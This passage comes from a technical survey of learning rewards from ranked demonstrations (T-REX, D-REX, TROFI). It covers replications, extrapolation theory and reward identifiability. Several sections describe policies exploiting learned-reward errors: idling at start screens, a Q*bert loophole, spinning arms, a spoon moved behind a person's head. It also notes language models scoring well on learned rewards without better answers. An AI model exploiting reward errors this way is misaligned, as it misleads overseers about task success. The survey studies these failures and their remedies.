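| Behavioural cloning | 583 |
| Constant reward | 436 |
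| Random reward | 300 |

In the main result from Sestini and colleagues, the learned reward outperforms the true one when each collection uses whichever share of ranked runs (5%, 10%, 50% or 100%) worked best for it. If every collection uses the same share, their results add up to slightly less than the true reward's total, whichever share is chosen. This is still a good result, and far better than cloning.

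On some collections, the learned reward worked better than the true one. Sestini and colleagues suggest that the learned reward made Q easier to learn. On one HalfCheetah collection, the correlation between Q's estimates and the actual discounted rewards was 0.56 with the learned reward and 0.14 with the true one. Rescaling the true reward to resemble the learned one also improved the policy, so at least part of the advantage came from the scale of the reward rather than from a better description of the task.

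TROFI failed on a set of tasks with a simulated robot hand, scoring a total of 128, compared with 707 for cloning. Training with the true reward scored no better, at 124, so the learned reward was probably not the cause. When Sestini and colleagues kept the learned rewards but switched to another training algorithm, the total rose to 588.

They also tested TROFI in a 3D game where the player has to cross a city. TROFI scored 34.5, compared with 34.4 for the true reward, 33.8 for cloning and 33.1 for a constant reward. Because these scores are so close, the game is weak evidence for their conclusion that ranking can replace a hand-written reward.

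Sestini and colleagues compare TROFI with other training methods but not with the best demonstration, so the paper does not show whether a policy can beat that demonstration.

### Independent tests

In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) compared T-REX with their own method, which tries to make the learner's behaviour acceptable to the demonstrator. They used PPO for every method that needed reinforcement learning and averaged three training runs instead of choosing the best. Each task had 100 demonstrations, from a mediocre PPO policy or, in the last row, from human players. They also tested a simpler version of T-REX that learned only the weights of features they had chosen, such as speed and height.

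| Task | Average unseen demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX with chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 116 | 194 | 199 | 199 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | 284 | −171 | 195 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 1,335 | 2,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,017 | 1,535 |
| Walker2D | 891 | 4,293 | 20 | 90 |
| Lunar Lander, human players | 173 | 303 | −569 | −310 |

T-REX beat the average demonstration in three of the six cases and the best demonstration in one, CartPole, where the maximum score is 200. With the chosen features, it beat the average in four cases and the best in two.

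These results are much weaker than the original ones, partly because the best demonstrations were much stronger. When Shah and colleagues removed the best 10% to 40% of demonstrations, T-REX did exceptionally well on HalfCheetah. But strong demonstrations cannot explain the failures on Lunar Lander and Walker2D, where T-REX fell far below the average. Its Walker2D score of 20 was about the same as the worst demonstration's 18. A reward that is negative at most steps would cause this by encouraging the robot to fall quickly, but Shah and colleagues do not say whether this happened. They did little tuning, so a more careful setup might improve the results.

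T-REX sometimes achieved a high true score without behaving like the demonstrators. In CartPole it kept the pole upright almost perfectly, but with much more sideways movement than the demonstrators. The true reward counts only the time before the pole falls, so it does not penalise the extra movement.

In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) tested the D-REX reward on a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of boats. They trained it on runs with at least 50% noise and checked its predictions on better runs. Its predictions were further from the true scores than those of their own method, SPLASH. The D-REX reward also fluctuated too much during a game to show clearly when a team had gained or lost an advantage.

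SPLASH used more information than D-REX, though. It removed training pairs whose ranking contradicted the game's score or result, whereas D-REX used only the noise levels. Crowley and colleagues did not train a policy on either reward. Their trials with real boats used a policy cloned from human demonstrations, so the trials do not show how well a policy trained on either reward would play.

### What a fair comparison needs

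The table shows which of the most useful comparisons each set of experiments includes.

| Comparison | T-REX | D-REX | TROFI | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best demonstration | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average over all training runs | Robots only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same algorithm with the true reward | Robots only | No | Yes | No |
| Constant reward | No | Atari only | Yes | No |
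| Human demonstrations | Five games | No | Four collections | One task |

Each training run in the average should include retraining the reward network, because a new sample of clips can give a different reward. Repeating only PPO shows how reliably PPO learns from one particular reward.

The baselines should also have the same information and amount of training as the learner. If T-REX gets a ranking, an imitation method should at least be able to train mainly on the best-ranked runs. A policy trained on a constant reward should use the same PPO settings and number of steps as one trained on the learned reward. If runs can end early, both a positive and a negative constant are worth testing, since a positive constant favours long runs and a negative one favours short runs.

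When the true reward is available for evaluation, progress beyond the demonstrator can be measured as

(learner − best demonstration) / (PPO with the true reward − best demonstration).

A score of 0 means that the learner equals the best demonstration, and 1 means that it does as well as PPO trained with the true reward. Unlike a percentage gain, this measure also works when returns are negative. On HalfCheetah, T-REX went 3.7 times as far as the best demonstration when given nine demonstrations but scored only 0.18, while with 24 it went 1.6 times as far and scored 0.49. On Ant with 40 demonstrations, it scored −0.37, which means it did worse than the best demonstration.

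## When a learned reward can be expected to hold beyond the data

A policy that outperforms every demonstration spends time in states that the demonstrations rarely or never reached, where nothing directly checks the learned reward. Brown and colleagues prove in their D-REX paper that a policy trained on this reward is still certain to beat the average demonstration if the demonstrator has enough room for improvement and the reward's error is small in every state.

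### The extrapolation theorem

Write the learned reward as R̂(s) = w·φ(s), a weighted sum of features. The features can be the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer, so this form covers the networks in T-REX and D-REX. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The true reward is R\*(s) = R̂(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the error in state s. The learner is then guaranteed to beat the demonstrations' average true return if

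J(π\*|R\*) − J(D|R\*) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

The terms are:

- J(π\*|R\*), the expected true return of π\*, the best possible policy.
- J(D|R\*), the average true return of the demonstrations. The left side is therefore the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible performance.
- ‖ε‖∞, the largest error in any state, ignoring its sign.
- ε_Φ, the largest difference between the learner and π\* in the discounted total of any one feature.
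- 1/(1 − γ), the discounted length of an endless run.

The proof calculates the learner's own shortfall. Let Φ_π be the list of discounted feature totals for a policy π, and E_π the discounted total of the errors ε(s) along its runs. For a learner with policy π̂,

J(π\*|R\*) − J(π̂|R\*) = w·(Φ_π\* − Φ_π̂) + (E_π\* − E_π̂).

The first term is at most ε_Φ, because no feature total differs by more than that and the weights add up to at most 1. Each error total lies between −‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) and +‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ), so the second term is at most 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ). If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than the sum of these limits, it is larger than the learner's shortfall, and the learner does better. (The last line of the printed proof has a minus sign where the theorem has a plus. The steps before it give the plus.)

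With γ = 0.99, the discounted length is 100 steps. If ε_Φ = 1, a worst-case reward error of 0.01 requires a shortfall above 1 + 2 = 3, and an error of 0.1 requires one above 1 + 20 = 21. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so with an error of 0.1 the second demonstrator has to fall short by more than a fifth of the available return. An error of 0.5 would require a shortfall above 101, which is impossible. This is expected, because a constant reward of 0.5 has an error of at most 0.5 and contains no information about the task.

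An ε_Φ of 1 is also a strict requirement. For features between 0 and 1, a discounted total can reach 100, so the learner has to match the best policy on every feature to within 1% of the maximum, which comes close to assuming that the learner succeeds. Brown and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can make ε_Φ small if the learned reward is perfect. But if the reward is slightly wrong, even a perfectly trained policy may behave very differently from π\*.

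The same proof gives a condition without this problem. A policy that maximises the learned reward has at least as high a learned return as π\*, so w·(Φ_π\* − Φ_π̂) is at most zero and ε_Φ can be dropped. This reduces the required shortfalls to 2 and 20. If training stops early, the policy's shortfall on the learned reward replaces ε_Φ in the condition, and this shortfall does not depend on the true reward.

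The theorem is also too strict about errors that are the same everywhere. If the learned reward is 0.1 too low in every state, the two error totals are equal and cancel out, but the theorem still adds 20 to the required shortfall. (This assumes that runs cannot end early.)

### What the theorem does not give

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner can beat its demonstrator even when the condition isn't met. For example, a huge error in a state that neither the learner nor the best policy visits makes ‖ε‖∞ huge without making the learner perform any worse.

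Checking the condition requires the true reward, because measuring the shortfall requires the best policy's true return and measuring the error requires the true reward in every state. The theorem can help explain why a method worked on a test task, but a user cannot use it to establish in advance that a learned reward is safe to maximise.

The guarantee is also only that the learner will beat the average demonstration. It is guaranteed to beat the best one only if the best one falls short of optimal by more than the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 points, the average demonstration falls 10 points short of optimal, and the best falls 2 points short. The learner will beat the average but may do worse than the best.

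According to the theorem, poor demonstrators are easier to beat, which fits the HalfCheetah tests by Shah and colleagues. But poor demonstrations may also produce a less accurate reward. This may be why T-REX, when given only the nine worst HalfCheetah demonstrations, fell further short of PPO trained on the true reward.

In his dissertation, Brown extends the theorem to demonstrations that record only states. The learner and demonstrator need the same kind of states, but their actions and dynamics can differ because the theorem's condition depends on the demonstrations only through their return. A robot could therefore outperform a human demonstrator by moving in ways a person cannot. The learned reward would also have to be accurate for those movements, although no demonstration contains them.

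### Reward ambiguity

The error can be large when the data fit many different rewards. Brown and colleagues define *reward ambiguity* as the volume of the set of weight vectors w consistent with the data, where w has length at most 1 so that the volume is finite.

Their three-action example shows how a ranking narrows the set of possible rewards. Actions *a*, *b* and *c* lead to states 1, 2 and 3, and the demonstrator always picks *a*. Each state has its own weight, equal to its reward. The three weights can be ordered in six ways, and by symmetry each order takes up a sixth of the volume of possible weights. The demonstrator's choice shows only that state 1 has the highest reward, which leaves two orders, or a third of the volume. Ranking the run through state 3 above the run through state 2 leaves one order, or a sixth.

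The example comes from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019), which also tests the idea on a 16-by-16 grid. Even rows had higher rewards than odd rows, but the best policy's route did not reveal this. A reward learned from that policy alone did not reflect the difference, but a reward learned from four ranked types of policy did. Policies trained on the second reward had an advantage of at least 20%, relative to the best policy's performance. This is modest evidence, since Castro wrote the paper in 2011 and says in its preamble that he would not send it out for review in its present form.

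Each comparison between two policies cuts the space of reward weights in two and keeps one side, called a half-space. Knowing the best policy gives one such cut for every other policy. A complete ranking of all policies gives the same cuts plus those between the other policies. Brown and colleagues prove that a complete ranking therefore never leaves more ambiguity about the reward than knowing only the best policy. Their result does not cover a dozen ranked runs, which give much less information than a complete ranking.

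A small volume does not guarantee a small worst-case error either. Suppose many comparisons closely constrain the reward weights for the cheetah's speed and foot dragging, but the cheetah stays upright in every run. The remaining set of weights may have a tiny volume, but the weight for lying on its back could still take any value within the limit. A policy trained on the reward might then learn to lie down because that gives the highest reward. Bayesian methods deal with this by keeping many candidate rewards instead of choosing one.

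### How far random comparisons go

Brown and colleagues derive a rule that each random comparison halves the number of wrong candidate rewards. After k comparisons, 1/2ᵏ of them remain, so seven comparisons are enough to remove 99%, regardless of the number of features.

The derivation starts with a finite list of candidate weights and a large pool of correct comparisons. Each comparison contradicts about half of the candidates. The derivation then assumes that the wrong candidates are spread evenly over the comparisons, so that each new random comparison removes half of the wrong candidates that remain.

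This last assumption fails even in a simple case. Suppose there are two features and comparisons in every direction are equally likely. Weights pointing 10 degrees away from the true ones conflict with one random comparison in 18, so they have a 67% chance of surviving seven. Candidates that survive the early comparisons are harder to eliminate because they tend to be close to the truth. On average, k comparisons leave 1/(k + 1) of the candidates, so seven leave an eighth, and removing 99% takes 99. The halving rule is more accurate when there are many features, because most wrong weights are then nearly at right angles to the true ones, and a random comparison has close to an even chance of eliminating them.

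Real comparisons are not random either. Brown and colleagues offer D-REX's noisy runs as a practical way to get variety, but the runs may be less varied than their number suggests. Suppose a cloned cheetah policy has feature totals of 2 for speed and 1 for foot dragging without noise, 1 and 2 at half noise, and 0 and 3 at full noise. All three comparisons require only that the weight on speed be greater than the weight on dragging. A hundred runs along this line would still remove only half of the candidates. Real feature totals won't follow a straight line, but runs that degrade the same policy in the same way will often be redundant.

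Labels can also be wrong, and a single false comparison rules out the true weights if the method treats it as a hard constraint. The pairwise ranking loss tolerates such errors better because it penalises rewards that disagree with a comparison instead of excluding them.

### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Ranking also helps with an older problem, which Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: any observed policy is optimal under many rewards, including one that is zero everywhere. More demonstrations of the same policy do not remove this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve it if the demonstrator acts partly at random in a known way.

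Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that data from more environments may not resolve. They split behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into a policy. If the planner may be irrational in unknown ways, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. A cheetah that shuffles slowly could be a competent planner with a reward for shuffling, a planner that shuffles whatever its reward, or a planner that has a reward against shuffling and does the opposite of what its reward favours.

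Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the degenerate ones, because these are among the simplest of all. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little code, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

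Whatever policy the learner chooses, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and reward. Without assumptions about the planner, the learner can't rule out that reward from observations. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the person's goals or reasoning that do not come from the observations.

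A ranking provides such an assumption. T-REX assumes that people usually rank the run with the higher true return first, and D-REX assumes that noise makes behaviour worse. Neither assumption follows from the recordings. For example, a viewer who always picked the video they thought was worse would make the same choices as a viewer with the opposite preferences who always picked the one they thought was better. T-REX's assumption is reasonable for people comparing two games of Breakout, but less so for tasks they find hard to judge.

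### What comparisons can identify

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible even with unlimited data. When the data are comparisons, this depends on how people make mistakes.

If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which T-REX's loss uses, they make more mistakes when two returns are close, so how often they prefer each option shows the size of the gap. With unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length, this determines the reward of every possible transition exactly.

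If people only compare complete runs from the start, their comparisons don't fully determine the reward. One can assign any number h(s) to each state s, as long as all starting states get the same number, and add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Each state's number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so over a whole run only the starting state's number remains. Every run's total therefore changes by the same amount, and no comparison changes. This kind of change, called potential shaping, is harmless because it never changes which policy is best.

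Perfectly accurate comparisons are less informative because they reveal only the order. In the three-state example, where the states are ranked 1, 3, 2, suppose the learner has to choose between *c* and a new action *d*, which leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability.

| Rewards for states 1, 2 and 3 | Value of *c* | Value of *d* | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | *c* |
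| 1, 0 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | *d* |

Both sets of rewards give the same ranking but different best actions. Skalse and colleagues therefore point out that noiseless comparisons are not enough to find the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. Asking people to compare gambles would help, for instance by having them choose between a certain visit to state 3 and an equal chance of visiting state 1 or state 2.

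T-REX's data are closer to the noiseless case. A ranking gives one order for each pair, with no frequencies. Brown and colleagues collected six votes per pair in some cases, but kept only the most common answer. Cutting runs into clips produces conflicting labels, but their frequencies depend on which runs the clips came from, and nobody judged the clips themselves. The sizes of T-REX's learned rewards therefore come partly from the network and the training procedure. This may matter little in a predictable task but could matter a lot in a risky one.

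Skalse and colleagues also studied rewards learned in one environment and used in another. They found that if a reward can depend on the next state, demonstrations may leave it essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently. T-REX's reward depends only on observed states, so this result does not apply to it directly. Their results assume unlimited data and people who follow the assumed model exactly, so a dozen ranked runs will reveal less about the reward.

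### Small average error, large loss

Even a reward that is almost always right can produce a bad policy. Training and validation measure average error on the recorded data, whereas the extrapolation theorem uses the largest error anywhere. The largest error matters because a policy that maximises the reward tends to reach states where the reward is too high.

Suppose the cheetah lies on its back in 0.1% of the recorded states, where the true reward is 0 but the learned reward is 1. The learned reward is correct in all other states, so its average error on the data is only 0.001. Suppose also that the best policy earns 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, its predicted return is 50, while a policy that keeps the cheetah on its back has a predicted return of 100. Reinforcement learning will therefore produce a policy that lies down, and its true return will be 0.

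The average error rose from 0.001 to 1 because the policy visits the faulty state 1,000 times as often as the data do. In general, if a policy visits no state more than κ times as often as the data do, then

error in its predicted return ≤ κ × (average error on the data) / (1 − γ).

Here the limit is 1,000 × 0.001 × 100 = 100, which equals the error in the example. If the policy reaches a state missing from the data, κ is infinite and the average error gives no guarantee. To beat the best demonstration, a policy usually has to change which states it visits, and that tends to raise κ.

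*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related limit for a learner that estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward that will follow it, and chooses higher-valued actions more often. The policy's loss is at most the average error in these values multiplied by

C = B√(|A|κ) / ((1 − γ)τ√p).

B is a limit on the size of the true values, |A| is the number of actions, and τ sets how randomly the policy acts. κ now measures how well the data cover the best policy, and p is the smallest probability the best policy gives any action. With everything else fixed, C becomes ten times as large if either γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 or κ becomes a hundred times as large.

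A high average return can hide the same problem during policy training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers a policy that pursues a proxy, a goal that usually coincides with the intended one. If the two differ in only 1% of training situations, and returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that fails completely in those situations loses at most 0.01 on average. It can therefore be nearly optimal in training and still fail badly once such situations become common. The paper proves that training for high average return permits this, while training to minimise the largest expected loss in any situation rules it out. Calculating that loss requires a reward, so if the reward is learned, the method would protect against errors in the policy but not errors in the reward.

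A reward can also work for the policy that trained alongside it and fail for a new one. McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied such failures in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by using learned rewards to train new, randomly initialized policies. A new policy may explore states the original policy never visited, so the original's high score is weak evidence that the reward is right.

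One remedy is to give more weight to training comparisons that resemble the policy's current behaviour, so that a comparison twice as likely under the current policy as in the original data counts twice. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) develops this approach and derives an error bound for it. Reweighting can correct for behaviour that was rare in the data, although the estimate becomes unreliable when a few comparisons carry most of the weight. If the behaviour was missing altogether, there is nothing to reweight, and someone has to collect new comparisons.

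## How an extrapolated reward goes wrong

A learned reward can rank every demonstration correctly for the wrong reason. In the earlier worked example, the walking robot's three demonstrations were ranked A below B below C. Suppose each record also includes the run's length in steps, and the robot covered exactly one metre per step in all three.

| Run | Distance | Falls | Length | Return with weights (1, −1, 0) | Return with weights (0, −1, 1) |
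|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| New run of 6 metres | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Standing still for ten steps | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first weights reward distance and the second reward length. Both give the demonstrations the same returns and therefore the same ranking loss, 0.49, so training on these runs does not favour either. Both also extrapolate correctly to the new run of 6 metres. Their rewards differ when a robot lasts a long time without going anywhere. With the second weights, standing still for ten steps earns five times as much as C. Standing carries no risk of a fall, so a policy trained on that reward will stand still.

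Training may end up between these extremes. If it starts from the all-zero reward, each comparison changes the weights on distance and length by the same amount, so they stay equal, as in (0.5, −1, 0.5). Standing still then earns 0.5 per step, while walking earns 1 per step minus 1 for each fall. A robot that walks like C earns 0.67 per step and should keep walking. One that falls more often than B, as a beginner probably does, earns more by standing still.

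A single run in which distance and length do not rise together would help distinguish the distance reward from the length reward. For example, if someone ranks standing still for ten steps below B, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss of the distance reward and 9 to the loss of the length reward. More runs in which distance and length rise together would not help, and neither would a test on held-out runs of that kind.

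Causal confusion means relying on a feature that correlates with success but does not cause it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it happens in a learned reward. A policy can make a similar mistake even when the reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, and agents can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

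### Failures in Atari games

#### Sitting at the start screen

D-REX is the closest real case to the robot that stands still. Its policy sometimes stayed at the start screen until Brown and colleagues added do-nothing runs at the bottom of the ranking.

The original ranking probably contained little evidence against doing nothing. D-REX made its bad runs by adding random actions, so even the worst runs showed a player pressing buttons. The sigmoid then gave every step a positive reward, so an endless run can score higher than a short one with better play. Suppose doing nothing earns 0.2 per step forever, while a beginner earns 0.5 per step but loses after 40 steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 20 for doing nothing and about 17 for playing.

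An observer would first notice that the game never starts. In the training log, the learned return would look healthy.

#### Long games of Pong

Brown and colleagues attribute T-REX's preference for long, undecided games of Pong to overfitting on the poor demonstrations, and Pong's scoring may explain how this happened. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so a player who loses 21–0 plays 21 points and one who loses 21–15 plays 36. Every demonstration was a loss, the best by six points, so a better score always meant a longer game.

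For a winning player, this relationship reverses, because a 21–0 win is as short as a 21–0 defeat. Rewarding long games therefore encourages better play only until the two sides are level. T-REX's policy lost by two points on average, close to the even score at which games are longest. With a reward of 1 per step, which favours only long games, the average loss was about five points.

Covering the score may have made this worse. Without it, the network had to learn about winning from the brief moments when the ball passes a paddle. An observer would first notice long games with the score nearly level.

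#### A trick in Q*bert

In Q*bert, a snake called Coily chases the player around a pyramid of cubes. T-REX scored 40 times as much as its best demonstration, although its learned reward matched the true score poorly. Brown and colleagues found that the policy had learned a repeatable way to score by making Coily jump off the edge, which no demonstration showed. They say D-REX's policy used a known loophole, but not whether it was the same trick.

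The learned rewards explain only part of these scores, since an agent trained with a reward of 1 per step reached three-quarters of D-REX's score. Any reward for staying alive may lead to the trick, because getting rid of Coily also removes a threat.

Here the true score is a poor guide to whether the policy learned the task. This result is T-REX's greatest success in the score table, but an observer would first notice that the policy repeats one trick, and would be disappointed if they wanted to see the pyramid completed.

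#### No points in Hero or Montezuma's Revenge

T-REX scored zero in both of these maze games. This can mean that the reward favours the wrong behaviour, or that it favours the right behaviour but PPO never discovers it.

In Hero, the problem was at least partly the reward, because its predictions matched the true score poorly. The reward network had still learned something about the game. Brown and colleagues found that the image with the lowest predicted reward showed the player's bomb killing the player instead of destroying a wall, though the image with the highest was hard to interpret. If the network learned that bombs are dangerous but not that they open the way forward, the policy might have learned to avoid them, but this is only a guess.

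In Montezuma's Revenge, exploration was probably a large part of the problem. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found that even 6,800 comparisons produced no progress there on their own. The same method reached about 3,000 points when it also had expert demonstrations to copy.

In either game, an observer would probably first notice a character that never gets past the opening part of the maze.

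### Accurate rankings and poor policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such failures systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their three main tasks, all simulated, were Reacher, in which a robot arm must touch a target; Feeding, in which a robot feeds a person with a spoon; and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

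They added different amounts of noise to a well-trained policy, as D-REX does with a cloned policy, and a program compared the resulting runs by true return. The largest data set had 52,326 comparisons, far more than T-REX used. Their reward network took both states and actions as input, while T-REX's took only states. They tested the network on 1,770 comparisons between new runs, then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

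| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons predicted correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate, policy trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned return of the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return of the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that policy training was not the main problem. In every task, the worse policy got a higher return under the learned reward, so PPO or a similar algorithm had optimized that reward as intended.

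In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Higher speeds came with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight, which produced a large return when the arm spun very fast. The network had correctly ranked a run with a folded arm below one that reached the target, but the training data did not include such fast spinning.

In Feeding, the network's reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. The two are equivalent while the spoon is in front of the face, where nearly all the training runs took place, but not once it passes the mouth, and the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In Itch Scratching, the last section of the arm moved in circles near the itch.

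Someone watching would notice the spinning arm, the spoon behind the head or the circling almost immediately, but none of these behaviors showed up in the accuracy on new comparisons.

#### What made the rewards worse

Tien and colleagues varied several parts of the setup:

- **Amount of data.** In Reacher, going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised the accuracy on new comparisons from 93.9% to 96.6%. The success rate rose only from 4% to 10%, and the average true return fell from −13 to −43. In Feeding, the extra data raised success from 6% to 60%.
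- **Irrelevant inputs.** Reacher improved almost steadily as the researchers removed inputs that do not affect the true reward, such as joint speeds. This did not help in Feeding, because the misleading input there, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, is also one the reward needs.
- **Network size.** Larger networks did not reliably lead to better policies.
- **Wrong labels.** Errors in the comparisons made policies much worse while the accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. In one Reacher test, only about 3% of the labels were wrong.
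- **Missing inputs.** In a separate Feeding experiment, hiding information about the food cut the success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so the robot did not need it to act well, but the network needed it to learn the reward.
- **Complicated goals.** Scratching requires contact, movement and limited force at the same time. The network did not learn this combination from the separate measurements, but performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input showing whether the robot had just scratched.

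The cheetah was an exception, because its learned reward roughly agreed with the true one when trained on at least 7,140 comparisons. Tien and colleagues point out that the cheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. T-REX's success with the cheetah is therefore weak evidence about tasks such as feeding a person.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

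As in the earlier example of the cheetah on its back, a policy tends to end up where the learned reward is too high. This happens even if the errors average zero. Suppose a robot can choose between 1,000 equally good gaits, and the learned reward gives each a return that is off by a random amount, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the gait with the highest learned return is overrated by about 3.2 points. Choosing from more gaits makes the expected error larger.

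PPO has a bias similar to that of picking the option with the highest learned return from a list. It keeps changes that raise the learned return, whether they improve the behaviour or exploit an error in the learned reward.

T-REX and D-REX learn the reward function before training the policy and don't update it afterwards, so errors in the reward go uncorrected when the policy reaches states absent from the reward network's training data.

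Language models have the same problem. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) notes that a fixed set of comparisons is unlikely to give accurate reward estimates for every answer. A model trained on those estimates can therefore score well without giving better answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives answer length as an example of a misleading feature, much like the length of the walking robot's run.

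Tien and colleagues measured how moving to new states affected learned rewards in Feeding. They compared two learned rewards with the true reward, using a distance that is zero for equivalent rewards. On the reward network's training data, the reward learned from partly wrong labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than the one learned from correct labels (0.165). On the states visited during policy training, the reward learned from partly wrong labels was further away (0.164) than the other (0.130).

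They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish that data from the policy's behaviour, and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. The classifier was frozen before policy training, so it had the same weakness as the reward. Even a penalty that worked would limit T-REX, because T-REX has to leave the data to beat the best demonstration.

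### Comparing the learner's own runs

The main remedy is to keep collecting comparisons while the policy trains. If the walking robot starts to stand still, a person can rate a clip of it walking above a clip of it standing, and the updated reward should favour walking. Training pushes the policy towards behaviour with the highest learned return, so its runs show people where the reward may be too high. D-REX used a simple version of this remedy when the researchers added do-nothing runs after seeing what the agent did without them.

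The best evidence comes from an experiment by Christiano and colleagues. When they collected preferences only at the start of training, the agent learned to play very long rallies in Pong, much like T-REX's long games. They explain that the policy's behaviour keeps changing, so a reward learned from early behaviour captures only part of the true reward.

New comparisons can also teach behaviour that nobody has demonstrated or described with a formula. Christiano and colleagues taught the one-legged Hopper to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

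They estimated that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours, which would have cost $36 at the 2017 US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. In their longest schedule, Ibarz and colleagues used 6,800 comparisons, which would take six to nine hours at three to five seconds each. They collected 500 at the start and spread the rest over training.

These sums are small, but somebody has to be available throughout training. The learner also has to produce bad behaviour before anyone can give it a low rating, which is harmless in Pong but not when a real robot is holding a spoon near someone's face.

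#### When fresh comparisons are not enough

Tien and colleagues tested the remedy on their own tasks. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with all the original runs, and continued training both the reward and the policy. The policies still performed poorly, even though the reward continued to predict comparisons accurately.

A shortage of labels cannot easily explain this. Even with the smallest data set of 40 runs, the procedure would produce 445 new comparisons per round, or more than 22,000 in total. The paper describes the experiment as preliminary, and each round included only a short period of further training. Still, the experiment shows that adding the learner's runs to the data does not guarantee a good reward.

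New comparisons also teach little if all the learner's runs are equally bad. In Montezuma's Revenge, a person comparing two clips of a player who gets nowhere would see almost no difference between them. Demonstrations help by taking the learner to more interesting parts of the game. Ibarz and colleagues found that using both demonstrations and comparisons typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Private Eye, however, adding comparisons to the demonstrations made performance much worse unless the program also used the demonstrations as examples of preferred behaviour.

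Updating the reward without asking anyone takes less effort. LEOS-IL, the method that infers each demonstrator's skill, does this by treating the learner's own runs as examples of poor behaviour. This works while the learner is a beginner, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the score becomes unreliable as the learner improves, because the method still treats good new behaviour as bad. This is a serious drawback when the learner is meant to outperform its demonstrators.

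### Asking for reasons

Another remedy is to get more information from each comparison. A person who prefers run C to run A can add "because it went further", which shows that the preference is based on distance rather than length. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) developed a way to train a reward on such reasons in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*.

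Their network turns each run into a list of numbers φ, and a language model turns the reason into a list ψ of the same length. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a remainder:

φ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + remainder.

Each part contributes to the run's predicted return. Training requires the first part's contribution to predict which run the person preferred. The version that worked best on the test below also penalises any difference between the two runs in the remainder's contribution. Features unrelated to the stated reason should then have little influence on the comparison.

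In the test, a simulated robot had to pick up or place the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. A program supplied the preferences and the reason, "the cube is larger". The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each reward ranked the picking runs correctly.

| Training | Original colours | Swapped colours |
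|---|---|---|
| Picking only, no reasons | 98% | 54% |
| Picking and placing, no reasons | 95% | 60% |
| Picking and placing, with reasons | 99% | 82% |

The rise from 60% to 82% is the fairest measure of what the reasons add, because both rewards were trained on the same two tasks. In a similar test with camera images, accuracy after the swap was 17% without reasons and 71% with them. The 17% score is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the reward trained without reasons followed colour.

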